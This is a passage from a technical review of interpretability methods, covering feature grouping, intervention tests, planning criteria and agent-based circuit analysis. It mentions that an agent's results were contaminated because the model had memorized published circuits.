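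GPT-5 mini is given both the prompt and the answer, so it could use the fact that Dallas is in Texas to produce a "Texas" group without relying on the feature descriptions. The instructions do require group names to come from the descriptions, and the pipeline didn't invent a group on the one prompt without suitable features, but that is a single case. A stronger test would use many prompts that the model under study answers from memory and count how often the pipeline still reports an intermediate step.

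The method also depends on features that are easy to describe. When Patel and colleagues ran it on neurons for the same 100 prompts, it grouped 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. ADAG is better suited to neurons because it forms its groups before anyone has to describe them.

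### Scores against human groups

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with those in the 15 human-annotated graphs from the circuit-tracer library. A language model described every feature in a group, then condensed these descriptions into one description of the group. A judge model used this group description in two tests. In feature detection, it also read ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. In text detection, it read ten passages and had to pick the five that activated features in the group. The incorrect options came from ungrouped features in the same graph.

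| Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | Not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | 10% | 50% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are as interpretable as the human ones or slightly more so. The evidence for "as interpretable" is stronger than the evidence for "slightly more so", because feature detection favors the pipeline. GPT-5 mini formed the groups by putting similar descriptions together, and feature detection measures how easily a judge can match similar descriptions. A human analyst might group two features because they have the same effect on later nodes, even if their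 descriptions have little in common. Such a group could be excellent and still score poorly on feature detection.

Text detection is fairer because the judge has to match actual passages, although the group description still comes from the same kind of feature descriptions. The pipeline's advantage nearly disappears on this test. With groups of similar size, the pipeline scored 81.7% or 82.1%, and the human groups scored 81.8%. Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with judges from Google and Anthropic. The pipeline kept its large lead in feature detection, but the human groups came out slightly ahead on text detection with both judges. Changing the judge rules out a preference for text from the same model, but the pipeline still has the advantage of having formed its groups from descriptions.

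The choice of distractors matters too, especially for the 93.4%. When the pipeline processes every feature, the ungrouped ones are those it filtered out, often because they concern grammar or punctuation, so they are easy to tell apart from a feature about Texas. But when a person groups 34 of 585 features, the other 551 include many that the person never opened, and some could belong in the group just as well as its actual members.

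A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 of the 551 ungrouped features fit a given human group. Each distractor then has a 3.6% chance of being one of them, and the chance that at least one of nine distractors fits is

1 − (1 − 20/551)⁹ ≈ 0.28

In more than a quarter of the questions, the judge would face two reasonable answers, though only one would count as correct. The figure of 20 is invented, but it is close to the roughly 26 features per group that the pipeline produces when it processes the whole graph.

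The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Feature detection stays between about 81% and 83% as the pipeline goes from 50 features to 200, then rises to 93.4% when it processes all of them and leaves no unexamined features among the distractors. Text detection should change less, since one misleading passage affects only part of the score. But the top-50 version leaves about as many features unexamined as a person does, so distractors can't easily explain its lead over the human groups, which probably comes from grouping by description. A fairer test would draw distractors from other groups in the same graph, which would also show whether the boundaries between groups are right.

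Uninformative groups can also score highly. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the names of all 1,885 groups. About 65% of the names referred to something visible in the prompt, such as "plus sign", 29% referred to outputting a number, and fewer than 1% (12 groups) referred to a step in the arithmetic. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues infer that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation.

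ADAG did better on addition, where its groups included sums near 42 and even sums. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is inexact, but the difference in evidence probably matters. ADAG compared neurons on 10,000 addition problems, while GPT-5 mini worked from general text, where a feature for numbers might respond mostly to years and prices. Some of GPT-5 mini's groups had names like "year digits".

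### Searching a thousand graphs

Because the pipeline costs little to run, researchers can look for interesting circuits without choosing prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues ran it on 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. They kept only sentences where Gemma-2-2B's most likely next word was correct but had a probability of at most 80%, which excludes the most predictable endings. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, rated each annotated graph for features such as hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used these ratings to select ten graphs, read them, and found two worth presenting.

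In one example, the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" leads to "Fork". The graph contains several groups about rivers, although the text doesn't mention water. When the model continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues suggest that it had planned the river in advance. A simpler possible explanation is that "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the model might need river features just to predict "Fork", without planning any later words. Suppressing those features and checking whether "Fork" becomes less likely, or only the later "River", would help distinguish the two explanations.

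The other graph is for a sentence that ends "won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continues with "Animated". The graph has separate groups for animation, documentaries and films, which correspond to award categories the model could name next.

Annotating 1,000 graphs of this size at about 5 cents each would cost around $50, while a person who spent an hour on each would need 1,000 hours. The search's miss rate is unknown because nobody read the other 990 graphs. The search can also find only what the descriptions show. If the most interesting graph in the collection had been about arithmetic, its groups would probably have had names like "plus sign", and nothing in them would have led GPT-5.4 to select it.

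### What each kind of evidence can separate

None of the three papers compares its groups with those from the other two methods. The table shows how each method would probably handle four cases that are difficult or important to get right. The entries are inferred from how the methods work, except for the "Dallas Texas" group, which ADAG formed.

| Case | Written descriptions | Behavior on probes | Attribution profiles |
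|---|---|---|---|
| A "synergy" feature that also responds to Michael Jordan | Probably leaves it out | Can include it with the Jordan features | Can include it with the Jordan features |
| A feature that is active before "Austin" but suppresses it | Separates it if the suppressed tokens are clear | Puts it in "Say (Austin)" | Separates it |
| Dallas features and Texas features | Separates them | Separates them | Merged them in ADAG |
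| "_6 + _9" and "sum ends in 5" | Probably merges them | Depends on the sums in the probes | May merge them |

Descriptions summarize what a feature does across many texts, so they work best when the feature plays its usual role in the prompt. If a polysemantic feature responds to both "synergy" and Michael Jordan but its description mentions only "synergy", a language model is unlikely to group it with the Michael Jordan features. Probes can correct this because they test the feature in a narrow setting, where its other meanings rarely come up.

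Attribution profiles are the only evidence here that includes each feature's measured effect on the output for the prompt itself, so they are reliable for separating features that promote an answer from features that suppress it. They are less reliable for separating successive steps on the same path. They can also miss differences between features in the addition case, because ADAG compares two features only on prompts where both appear. A "_6 + _9" feature and a "sum ends in 5" feature would both be active on 36 + 59, and could have very similar profiles there. Sums that distinguish them, such as 37 + 58, are left out of the comparison because the first feature is inactive on them. Clustering might still separate the two features based on their similarities to other features, but it would do so without the most direct evidence that they differ.

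The methods also need different amounts of input. Patel and colleagues' pipeline can group the features in a single graph of any kind, so it suits a search through Wikipedia. Probe prompting needs a few new prompts for each graph and rules that fit the language. ADAG can in principle run on one prompt, but its published results use sets of similar questions, which someone has to write with a particular behavior in mind.

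A method that combines several kinds of evidence could use one kind to correct errors from another. Patel and colleagues propose giving the language model each feature's layer, position and edges, which would help it tell successive steps apart. Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to accept additional kinds of evidence, including a feature's raw activations and the effects of steering it.

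## Testing a labeled circuit by intervening on supernodes

An intervention can provide evidence against a circuit diagram that scoring its labels cannot, but the analyst first has to make a prediction from the diagram that could turn out to be wrong.

### From a diagram to a prediction

If the acronym diagram is right, suppressing "Digital" should weaken "say D_", "say DA_", "say DAG" and the output "DAG", but leave "say _A" roughly unchanged, because it depends on "Analytics". Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing the features for each word weakened the matching letter features, and that suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

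Predicting which groups should stay the same is just as important. In the Michael Jordan diagram, the path from the athlete and the path from "sport" run in parallel, so suppressing one group should reduce "basketball" without much effect on the other group, and this is what happened. If suppressing one group had also suppressed the other, "basketball" would still have become less likely, but the diagram would have been wrong.

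The prediction should also come before the result. For 36 + 59, the diagram implies that suppressing the "ends in 6" features will weaken the path for the last digit and spare the path for the approximate size of the sum. Both happened, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits, because an explanation that fits one result can fail on another. If the model had used the remaining digit twice, 9 + 9 would explain the 8, but suppressing "ends in 9" should then give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91.

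### Constrained patching

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so an experiment that turns down feature A has to specify how to intervene across those layers. Running the model and changing A's output at every layer it writes to can count the same effect twice. In the original model, the activity that A reproduces at layer 3 may partly result from the activity it reproduces at layer 2. Changing layer 2 would then already change layer 3, and a separate edit at layer 3 would add the same effect again.

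Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching. Suppose a circuit has the form A → B → C → output, with A in layer 1, B in layer 4 and C in layer 9.

1. Run the model normally and save its attention patterns and the output of every MLP.
2. Choose a new activation for A and a range of layers to edit, here layers 1 to 3.
3. At each layer in the range, work out how much A's contribution would change, and add that change to the saved MLP output.
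4. Run the model again with the saved attention patterns. Hold the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 at their edited outputs, and let the model calculate the later ones itself.
5. Compare B, C and the output with their original values.

B will almost certainly respond as the graph predicts, because with attention frozen and the first three MLPs held fixed, A's change reaches B through the same linear connections the software used to calculate the edge. Suppose B's input is 10, of which A supplies 6, and its threshold is 2. Setting A to zero lowers the input to 4, so B stays active but weaker. Setting A to the negative of its original value lowers the input to 10 − 12 = −2, and B switches off. Ameisen and colleagues say the test confirms such a direct effect "for free".

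The effect on C, by contrast, depends on how the model's own MLPs in layers 4 to 8 respond to the change, and they need not respond as the transcoder's features would. If C weakens and the output changes as predicted, the test supports the indirect part of the circuit. It doesn't prove that the effect went through B, because A may also have a direct edge to C. The analyst can check this by suppressing B on its own, or by suppressing A while holding B at its original value.

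The edited range also has to stop early enough for B to pass its change on to C. If it ran through layer 8, all the MLPs between A and C would be held fixed, which would block that change. In the acronym circuit, the "Analytics" features act mostly through letter features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and shrink as they extended the range further.

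An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range so that they can affect one another. It captures more of the indirect effects, but errors can build up because each step converts back and forth between features and model activity.

The test is most informative at the model's output, where the graph is least reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the model's output, which are easy to interpret and which the patching procedure does not guarantee.

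Freezing attention also prevents the test from showing whether suppressing A would have made the model attend to a different word. Leaving attention free makes the test more realistic, but a failed prediction then has more possible explanations.

### Layer range, strength and group size

Even after fixing the procedure, the analyst has to choose several settings. In the acronym tests, Ameisen and colleagues tried different final layers for each group and reported the range that reduced the answer's score most. They describe their validation as "very coarse", partly for this reason and partly because they usually change several features at once and check only the direction of the effects.

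Steering strength is the number that multiplies a feature's activation. A strength of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses its sign. Removing a group of features often changes the output very little, so Ameisen and colleagues commonly use negative values. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that stronger steering compensates for the rest. When they add a feature that is inactive on the prompt, they often set its activation well above its usual level. Lindsey and colleagues also needed larger values for some replacements in the Dallas circuit, especially when the new features represented something other than a US state.

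Group size affects how strong an intervention needs to be. Suppressing "say _A" at −1 barely changed the score of "DAG", but suppressing it at −5 had a clear effect. The group contains a single feature, which also acts on the answer indirectly, through "say DA_". An analyst who tested every group at −1 might have concluded that the second letter's path didn't matter.

A strong intervention can also cause effects that have little to do with the circuit, because it puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering an SAE feature for the health effects of coffee worked well at a strength of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) treats a single steering run as one cell in a grid of possible tests. One feature in that study seemed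 to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself, but produced a different kind of text at higher strengths.

It is reasonable to try several settings, but each one is another chance to succeed by accident. If a meaningless group had a 5% chance of producing the desired answer at any one setting, and the settings were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

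Any comparison group should therefore get the same search.

The choice of groups can introduce bias too. To test intermediate steps, Patel and colleagues used software to find the right group by matching the state or country name to the group labels. They removed false matches by hand and left out groups that the software had missed because of wording, such as "Portuguese" for Portugal. The intervention results therefore cover only groups whose labels were easy to match.

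### What a successful test can support

If an analyst suppresses a supernode labeled "Texas" and the model stops answering "Austin", the result could support three different claims, each of which requires a separate comparison to test.

| Claim | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| These features matter | The same number of other features from the same layers, changed by the same amount |
| They matter as a group | Each member alone, and equally large groups with members from different supernodes |
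| The label is right | A test where rival labels imply different results |

To support the claim that the features matter, the analyst has to rule out that any change of the same size would have had the same effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered selected SAE features on multiple-choice questions and compared them with random active features. Steering the selected features changed the gap between answer scores more. Once the analysis accounted for context and the size of the intervention, this difference remained clear at one of the two sites, but not at the other or when the two were combined.

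Random features are also a weak baseline, since most of them have little to do with the answer. A stronger baseline is the most influential nodes in the graph, chosen without regard to their meaning. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares attribution graphs from before and after an edit to a fact, tested its selected nodes against an equal number of these. Adding the top 5% of its selected nodes moved the target's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for nodes chosen by influence. This is good evidence for the selection method, but the nodes had no labels, so the result doesn't settle the other two claims.

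A group of features may matter even if no single member does, because the remaining features can compensate for the loss of one. *Steering grids* found that several features together had a role that steering them one at a time did not reveal. But a large joint effect doesn't show that the analyst grouped the features correctly. For example, ablating ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group had a large effect even though the group merged two steps.

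Suppression is not specific enough to test a label, because suppressing features for "Texas", "the American South" or "say Austin" could make "Austin" less likely. To separate "Texas" from "say Austin", an analyst could activate the group on a prompt that asks for a different fact about a state, such as its largest city. A "Texas" group should lead to "Houston", and a "say Austin" group to "Austin". Swapping in another state's features is also a stricter test than suppression, because the model has to produce one particular new answer.

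### Swapping one entity for another

Probe prompting groups features by how they behave on related prompts. Birardi and Paulo used swaps to test these groups in Gemma-2-2B on four kinds of question: the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the artist who made a painting.

In one example, the original prompt mentions Fort Wayne, so the answer is Indianapolis. The researchers suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital, and amplified the corresponding features from a graph for Minnesota. The model then began its answer with "St", for Saint Paul. By default, suppression used a strength of −2 and amplification a strength of 20. Attention was free to change.

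They ran every ordered pair of entities in each domain, including 2,450 pairs of states. The groups fall into three fields: the input, such as the city; the intermediate step, such as the state; and the answer, such as the capital. For each pair, they tried all seven combinations of one, two or three fields. If the default strength failed, they tried a range of others. They counted the best result for each pair, so a pair succeeded if any attempt did.

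The experiment used two controls. The random control drew features from outside all the relevant groups, matching the labeled set's number of features in each layer, and used the best of three draws. The influence-matched control added features in descending order of influence until their total influence equaled that of the labeled set. Both controls included the search over strengths but not the search over fields. The table separates the two searches and shows the percentage of successful swaps.

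| Domain | Labeled groups, no search | Labeled, strength search | Labeled, strength and field search | Random, strength search | Influence-matched, strength search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 31.4 | 43.1 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 6.7 | 15.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 23.5 | 25.8 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 4.4 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

Birardi and Paulo's headline result for US capitals is a success rate of 72.8%, against 0.7% and 4.2% for the controls. It is fairer to compare the controls with 43.1%, because all of these figures then come from searching over strengths but not fields, and the advantage is still large. In the books domain, though, most of the success depends on choosing the right fields.

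For US capitals, an appendix table gives a success rate of 4.6% for individual random draws at the default strength. The best of three draws can't succeed less often than an average draw, so this conflicts with the best-of-three result of 0.7%, unless the two tables scored success differently. Even 4.6% is well below the labeled groups' 31.4% without any search. The 4.6% also gives a rough limit on what the missing field search could have added to the random result. If each of seven random combinations succeeded 4.6% of the time, at least one would succeed on no more than 7 × 4.6%, or about 32%, of pairs, compared with 69.8% for the labeled groups with the field search alone.

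The influence-matched figures are the same in the main table and the appendix, but some cover fewer pairs than the figures for the labeled groups. The appendix lists 132 pairs for products, but its percentages and counts are consistent only with 90. On those 90 pairs, the labeled groups succeeded 50.0% of the time and the control 1.1%. For paintings, the comparison covers 56 of the 90 pairs, and the labeled groups succeeded nine times and the control four times. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23), so the paintings results give little evidence that the labeled groups do better than influential features in general.

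A swap counted as a success if the target answer, or sometimes just a word or fragment of it, appeared anywhere in a short continuation. In a swap from *La Grande Jatte* to *Water Lilies*, "Claude" counted as a success even though "Georges" remained much more likely for most of the continuation. The same rule applied to the controls, so it doesn't explain their lower scores. But the percentages overstate how often the model simply gave the new answer.

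The intervention method is also looser than constrained patching. Birardi and Paulo add each feature's output at later layers as the model runs, an approach Ameisen and colleagues avoid because it can count effects twice. A strength of 20 in their experiments therefore isn't comparable with the same strength elsewhere. A strength of 20 was also usually too high, since successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9.

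### Which fields produced the swap

Steering more of the circuit often made the result worse. For US capitals at the default strength, steering the state and capital groups together succeeded on 43.6% of pairs, but adding the city group reduced this to 31.5%. For books, steering the book and author groups succeeded on 66.7% of pairs, and adding the character group reduced this to 5.6%.

Amplifying three groups at full strength may disrupt the model too much, but that can't be the whole reason, because searching for a better strength raised the three-field result for books only to 15.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that input features represent what the model reads, while the other fields represent what it should produce. Amplifying features for a new character may therefore interfere with an answer that the other groups could have produced.

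The choice of fields also affects what a successful intervention shows. If amplifying "Say (Austin)" makes the model output "Austin", the result confirms that the group promotes the word, but it doesn't show whether the model first identified Texas. Steering only the state group is a better test of that intermediate step, and it produced the target capital on 24.1% of pairs at the default strength. This result supports the state labels, though some of those features could also promote the capital directly.

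Birardi and Paulo learned much less from suppression. On US capitals, intervening on the labeled features removed the original answer from 92.8% of outputs, but intervening on random features removed it from 83.4%. In the other three domains, random features removed it more often than the labeled ones. Because answers are easy to remove, an analyst who sees "Austin" disappear after suppressing a "Texas" group has learned little about the label. The Dallas tests by Lindsey and colleagues are more convincing because the team also predicted which internal groups would remain active and what kind of answer would replace "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features led to other state capitals, while suppressing "say a capital" led to words that were not capitals.

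Some failed swaps can reveal that a label is too broad or names the wrong thing. When Birardi and Paulo steered from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The Kansas group seems to represent cities in Kansas more than the state and its capital. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the target was the founder, Palmer Luckey, but the "company" group led the model to say "Rift", an Oculus product. These interpretations are based on individual cases.

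Paintings were difficult because the answer was a first name such as "Claude", which has many uses outside art, and because the groups for the painter and the first name overlapped. The painting graphs also had the highest share of error nodes of any domain, at 17%, so the intervention could reach less of the computation.

### Human and automatic groups on the Dallas circuit

Birardi and Paulo also compared automatic groups with human ones. Only the Dallas prompt had a public human annotation, so Dallas was always the target, and each of the other 49 states served once as the source. The source groups were automatic in every condition, and the conditions differed only in which features the researchers amplified to produce "Austin".

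| Features amplified | Successful swaps out of 49 | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| Human-selected features with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |
| 10 most influential | 3 | 10 |
| 21 most influential | 3 | 21 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 100 |
| 200 most influential | 1 | 200 |

A difference of two swaps is too small to show whether the human or automatic groups worked better. Both did far better than unlabeled features chosen by influence, even when there were more of those features and they had more total influence.

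The main text describes the condition with no successes as a random control, but the appendix shows that it used the human-selected features with their labels shuffled. Shuffling changed which features the software treated as the city, state or capital, and therefore which ones it amplified in each attempt. The shuffled labels got the same search over fields and strengths as the real ones, so their lack of successes is good evidence that the search alone couldn't produce them. The control is imperfect because the shuffled sets carried less than a third as much influence as the human groups.

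In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo gave the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features their labels from the automatic method and had the software search over fields. Steering these sets succeeded on 63%, 69% and 82% of source states. Without the labels and the field search, the success rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%. About 90% of the top 21 features were already in the labeled groups, so the labeled method's advantage came largely from grouping the features to steer together.

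This supports using the groups to guide interventions, but it doesn't show that their exact names are right, since any name that put a feature in the same field would give the same result. All the swaps in this comparison also end in "Austin", so a group that only promotes that word could succeed in every one of them.

### Two conditions for calling something a plan

Some labels describe more than a concept. Calling a feature a "plan" implies that the model chose a later word and then prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this claim. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that

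- causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the very next token (forward planning), and
- causes the model to produce earlier text that makes it fit (backward planning).

Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas", and later writes "is Austin". If suppressing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the representation meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Reading a future word from the model's activity isn't enough to show either condition, since the model may not use that information.

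Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is the right next word if "accountant" is to follow. Their circuits have the form "accountant" → "say an" → "an". They used rules to select the planning features by their top activations or the words they promote. On examples that a model got right, they set these features to zero, and on examples it got wrong, they multiplied them by five.

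Removing the features made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Both interventions had almost no effect when the correct answer was "a", the more common article, which probably depends less on planning. Removing random features sometimes hurt performance too, but amplifying random features did not improve it. As in the swap experiments, producing the right answer was therefore a more specific test than preventing it.

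A simpler explanation was still possible, that the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, perhaps because the two words often appear together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, which blocked the route through "say an". The effects became much weaker, and amplification hurt as often as it helped. This tests whether A acts through B in the chain A → B → C, and the result supports the middle step of the circuit as well as the features at its start.

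Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line, using a strength of −3, and added features for another rhyme at a strength of 7, values they found by manual search. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning. The largest model normally rhymes about 60% of the time.

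To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the steered model complete each one. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so although steering had changed the earlier words, the changes did not make the new rhyme fit better. It is therefore reasonable to label such a feature "rhymes with -ayed", but labeling it "plan for the line" would overstate the finding.

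The location of an effect can also be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes at the line break before it writes a line, and that steering those features worked only at that position. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar intervention on seven combinations of small open models, CLTs and rhymes. Steering again worked at only one position, but that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, or in one case one token earlier.

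Random features also had their strongest effects at the last token, so this position isn't specific to rhyme features. The rhyme features differed in the size of their effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the rhyme feature raised the probability of its target word to 0.48, while no random feature raised the probability of its own preferred word above 0.000004. The rhyme features clearly promote their words, but a feature that affects only the next token doesn't meet the condition for forward planning.

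Jacopin also steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of runs, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. The label "say X" fits that result much better than "plan to rhyme with X". Jacopin doesn't take this to refute the Claude finding, because the models were far smaller than Claude and the search selected features by the words they promote. Such a search would tend to find say-X features and could have missed a plan stored in other features.

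## Comparing machine explanations with human ones

The obvious way to check a language model's explanation of a circuit is to see whether it agrees with an existing human explanation of the same circuit. The scores that Patel and colleagues and Arora and colleagues gave to human and automatic work can't establish this, because two explanations can score equally well and still disagree. The check also assumes that the human explanation is correct, which several studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt.

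### An agent and six published circuits

In March 2026, a team of interpretability researchers tried this check on an agent, a language model that designs and runs its own experiments. The reference circuits consist of attention heads, plus MLPs in one case, rather than transcoder features. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own rule for which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them.

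| Task | Model | Example | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | Same task | 7 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → a number above 32 | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "Chief Executive Officer", then "CE" → "O" | 3 |
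| Colored objects | GPT-2 XL | Give the color of one object in a list | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Name the object in one of several boxes | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component at a time. It begins with data on where the head attends and which tokens its output promotes, writes two to five hypotheses, and designs experiments to tell them apart. It can write new prompts, and it must also try patching, which replaces the head's output on one prompt with its output on another. When the evidence seems sufficient, the agent writes a short description. Claude then sorts all the components into groups based on their descriptions.

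For example, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has the published label "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent saw that the head attended mainly to the recipient. It then tried other verbs, reversed the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting, but doesn't do this for companies.

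The team measured how closely the agent's component descriptions and groups matched the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, but a one-pass baseline that used the same model and could not revise its hypotheses did about as well. Either the agent learned little from its extra experiments, or the comparison could not detect what it learned. When the team looked more closely, they found several problems with the comparison.

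### Labels that do not fit their heads

Some published labels describe their components poorly. One head labeled "previous token" attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could lose points for it.

The entity-tracking circuit has 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly find the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the prompt. The team checked all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%. Another head promoted a wrong object from the prompt more strongly than any other token 66% of the time.

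The patching results supported the label more. If a head lowered the probability of the right answer, replacing its output should often make that answer more likely. This happened in at most 18% of examples for any head in the group. A head can also contribute to fetching an object without giving it the most attention. The label may therefore fit the group as a whole but be wrong for many of its heads, which matters when a score compares descriptions head by head. The groups also overlap. Head 23 in layer 11 belongs to three of the four entity-tracking groups, so it has no single correct group.

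An accurate human explanation may be only one of several accurate explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced a network's behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a reported group of neurons in pretrained language models to look for similar alternatives. They were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. So a machine explanation that differs from the published human one is not necessarily worse.

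### Remembering and guessing

Agreement with the published explanation can be misleading too, because the model may have been trained on the paper. When asked about the indirect-object circuit without any tools, Claude gave the layer and head numbers of at least 16 of the 18 heads and placed them in the right groups, though it also wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5, which judged the descriptions, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

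The team would have had trouble noticing this from the agent's work alone, because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. Its reproductions of the circuit also contained mistakes, even though it knew the published answer.

Claude did not recall the entity-tracking paper, but it guessed that early heads would link objects to boxes, middle heads would carry that information forward, and late heads would retrieve the right object. This is close to the published account, and much of it follows from what the task requires.

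To find out how much the experiments mattered, the team corrupted their results on the GPT-2 indirect-object task. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Both systems got much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so they were not relying on memory alone. Below that level, the noise made little difference. Memory could explain this, but so could the way the noise was mixed in. Suppose a head's output gives one name a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.5, that name keeps 0.45 and a random token also gets 0.45. The false peak would probably land on a different token in each prompt, so a careful reader could still notice that the true peak stayed on the recipient.

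The Dallas circuit carries the same risk. Descriptions of it have been public since March 2025, so a newer model that labels a group "Texas" may be repeating descriptions from its training data.

Comparing only the final answers also leaves out how the agent reached them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that reads the code, reruns the experiments and tests whether the findings hold in new settings. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research by agents and people. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, caught 67 of the 87 problems the judges had found, and reported 51 more. When it could not run the code, or could read only the written report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. Some of the 51 extra problems may be false alarms, because the evaluator ran three times and a check counted as failed if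 any run failed it. Still, this approach can catch an agent that reports the right conclusion without testing it.

### Exchanging components

The March team also proposed a measure that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The team exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, those that determine what it copies. They defined the distance between two heads as

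distance = ½ (√JSD₁ + √JSD₂)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an exchange, and it is zero if those probabilities don't change. The two terms are for the two kinds of weights. The team used 40 examples per task.

From these distances, the team calculated the silhouette score, which the evaluation of ADAG also used. For a head at an average distance *a* from the rest of its own group and *b* from the nearest other group, it is

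(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A head with *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.25 scores 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.20. The table gives the average for each grouping.

| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent: mean / best | One-pass: mean / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.12 | −0.08 / 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.30 |
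| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.08 |

The published groups are much tighter than random ones, which suggests that the measure captures something the human experts also saw. They are usually tighter than the average machine grouping too, but on three of the five circuits, the best machine grouping was tighter than the published one. Some of that is luck, since these are the best of several runs. The published groups score only 0.02 on colored objects, so they are not a firm standard.

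Like the completeness and replacement scores, the measure ignores labels, so calling every name mover an "induction head" would not change it. An agent could also still get the published score by recalling the published groups from memory. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but read information that the model stores differently at each depth, so exchanging them would do damage. The team presents the measure as a proof of concept.

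A version of this test for attribution graphs might swap the input or output vectors of two features in a supernode. That could work for the three "Digital" features in the acronym circuit. It would be a stricter test of the six Texas features in the Gemma graph, which are in six different layers.

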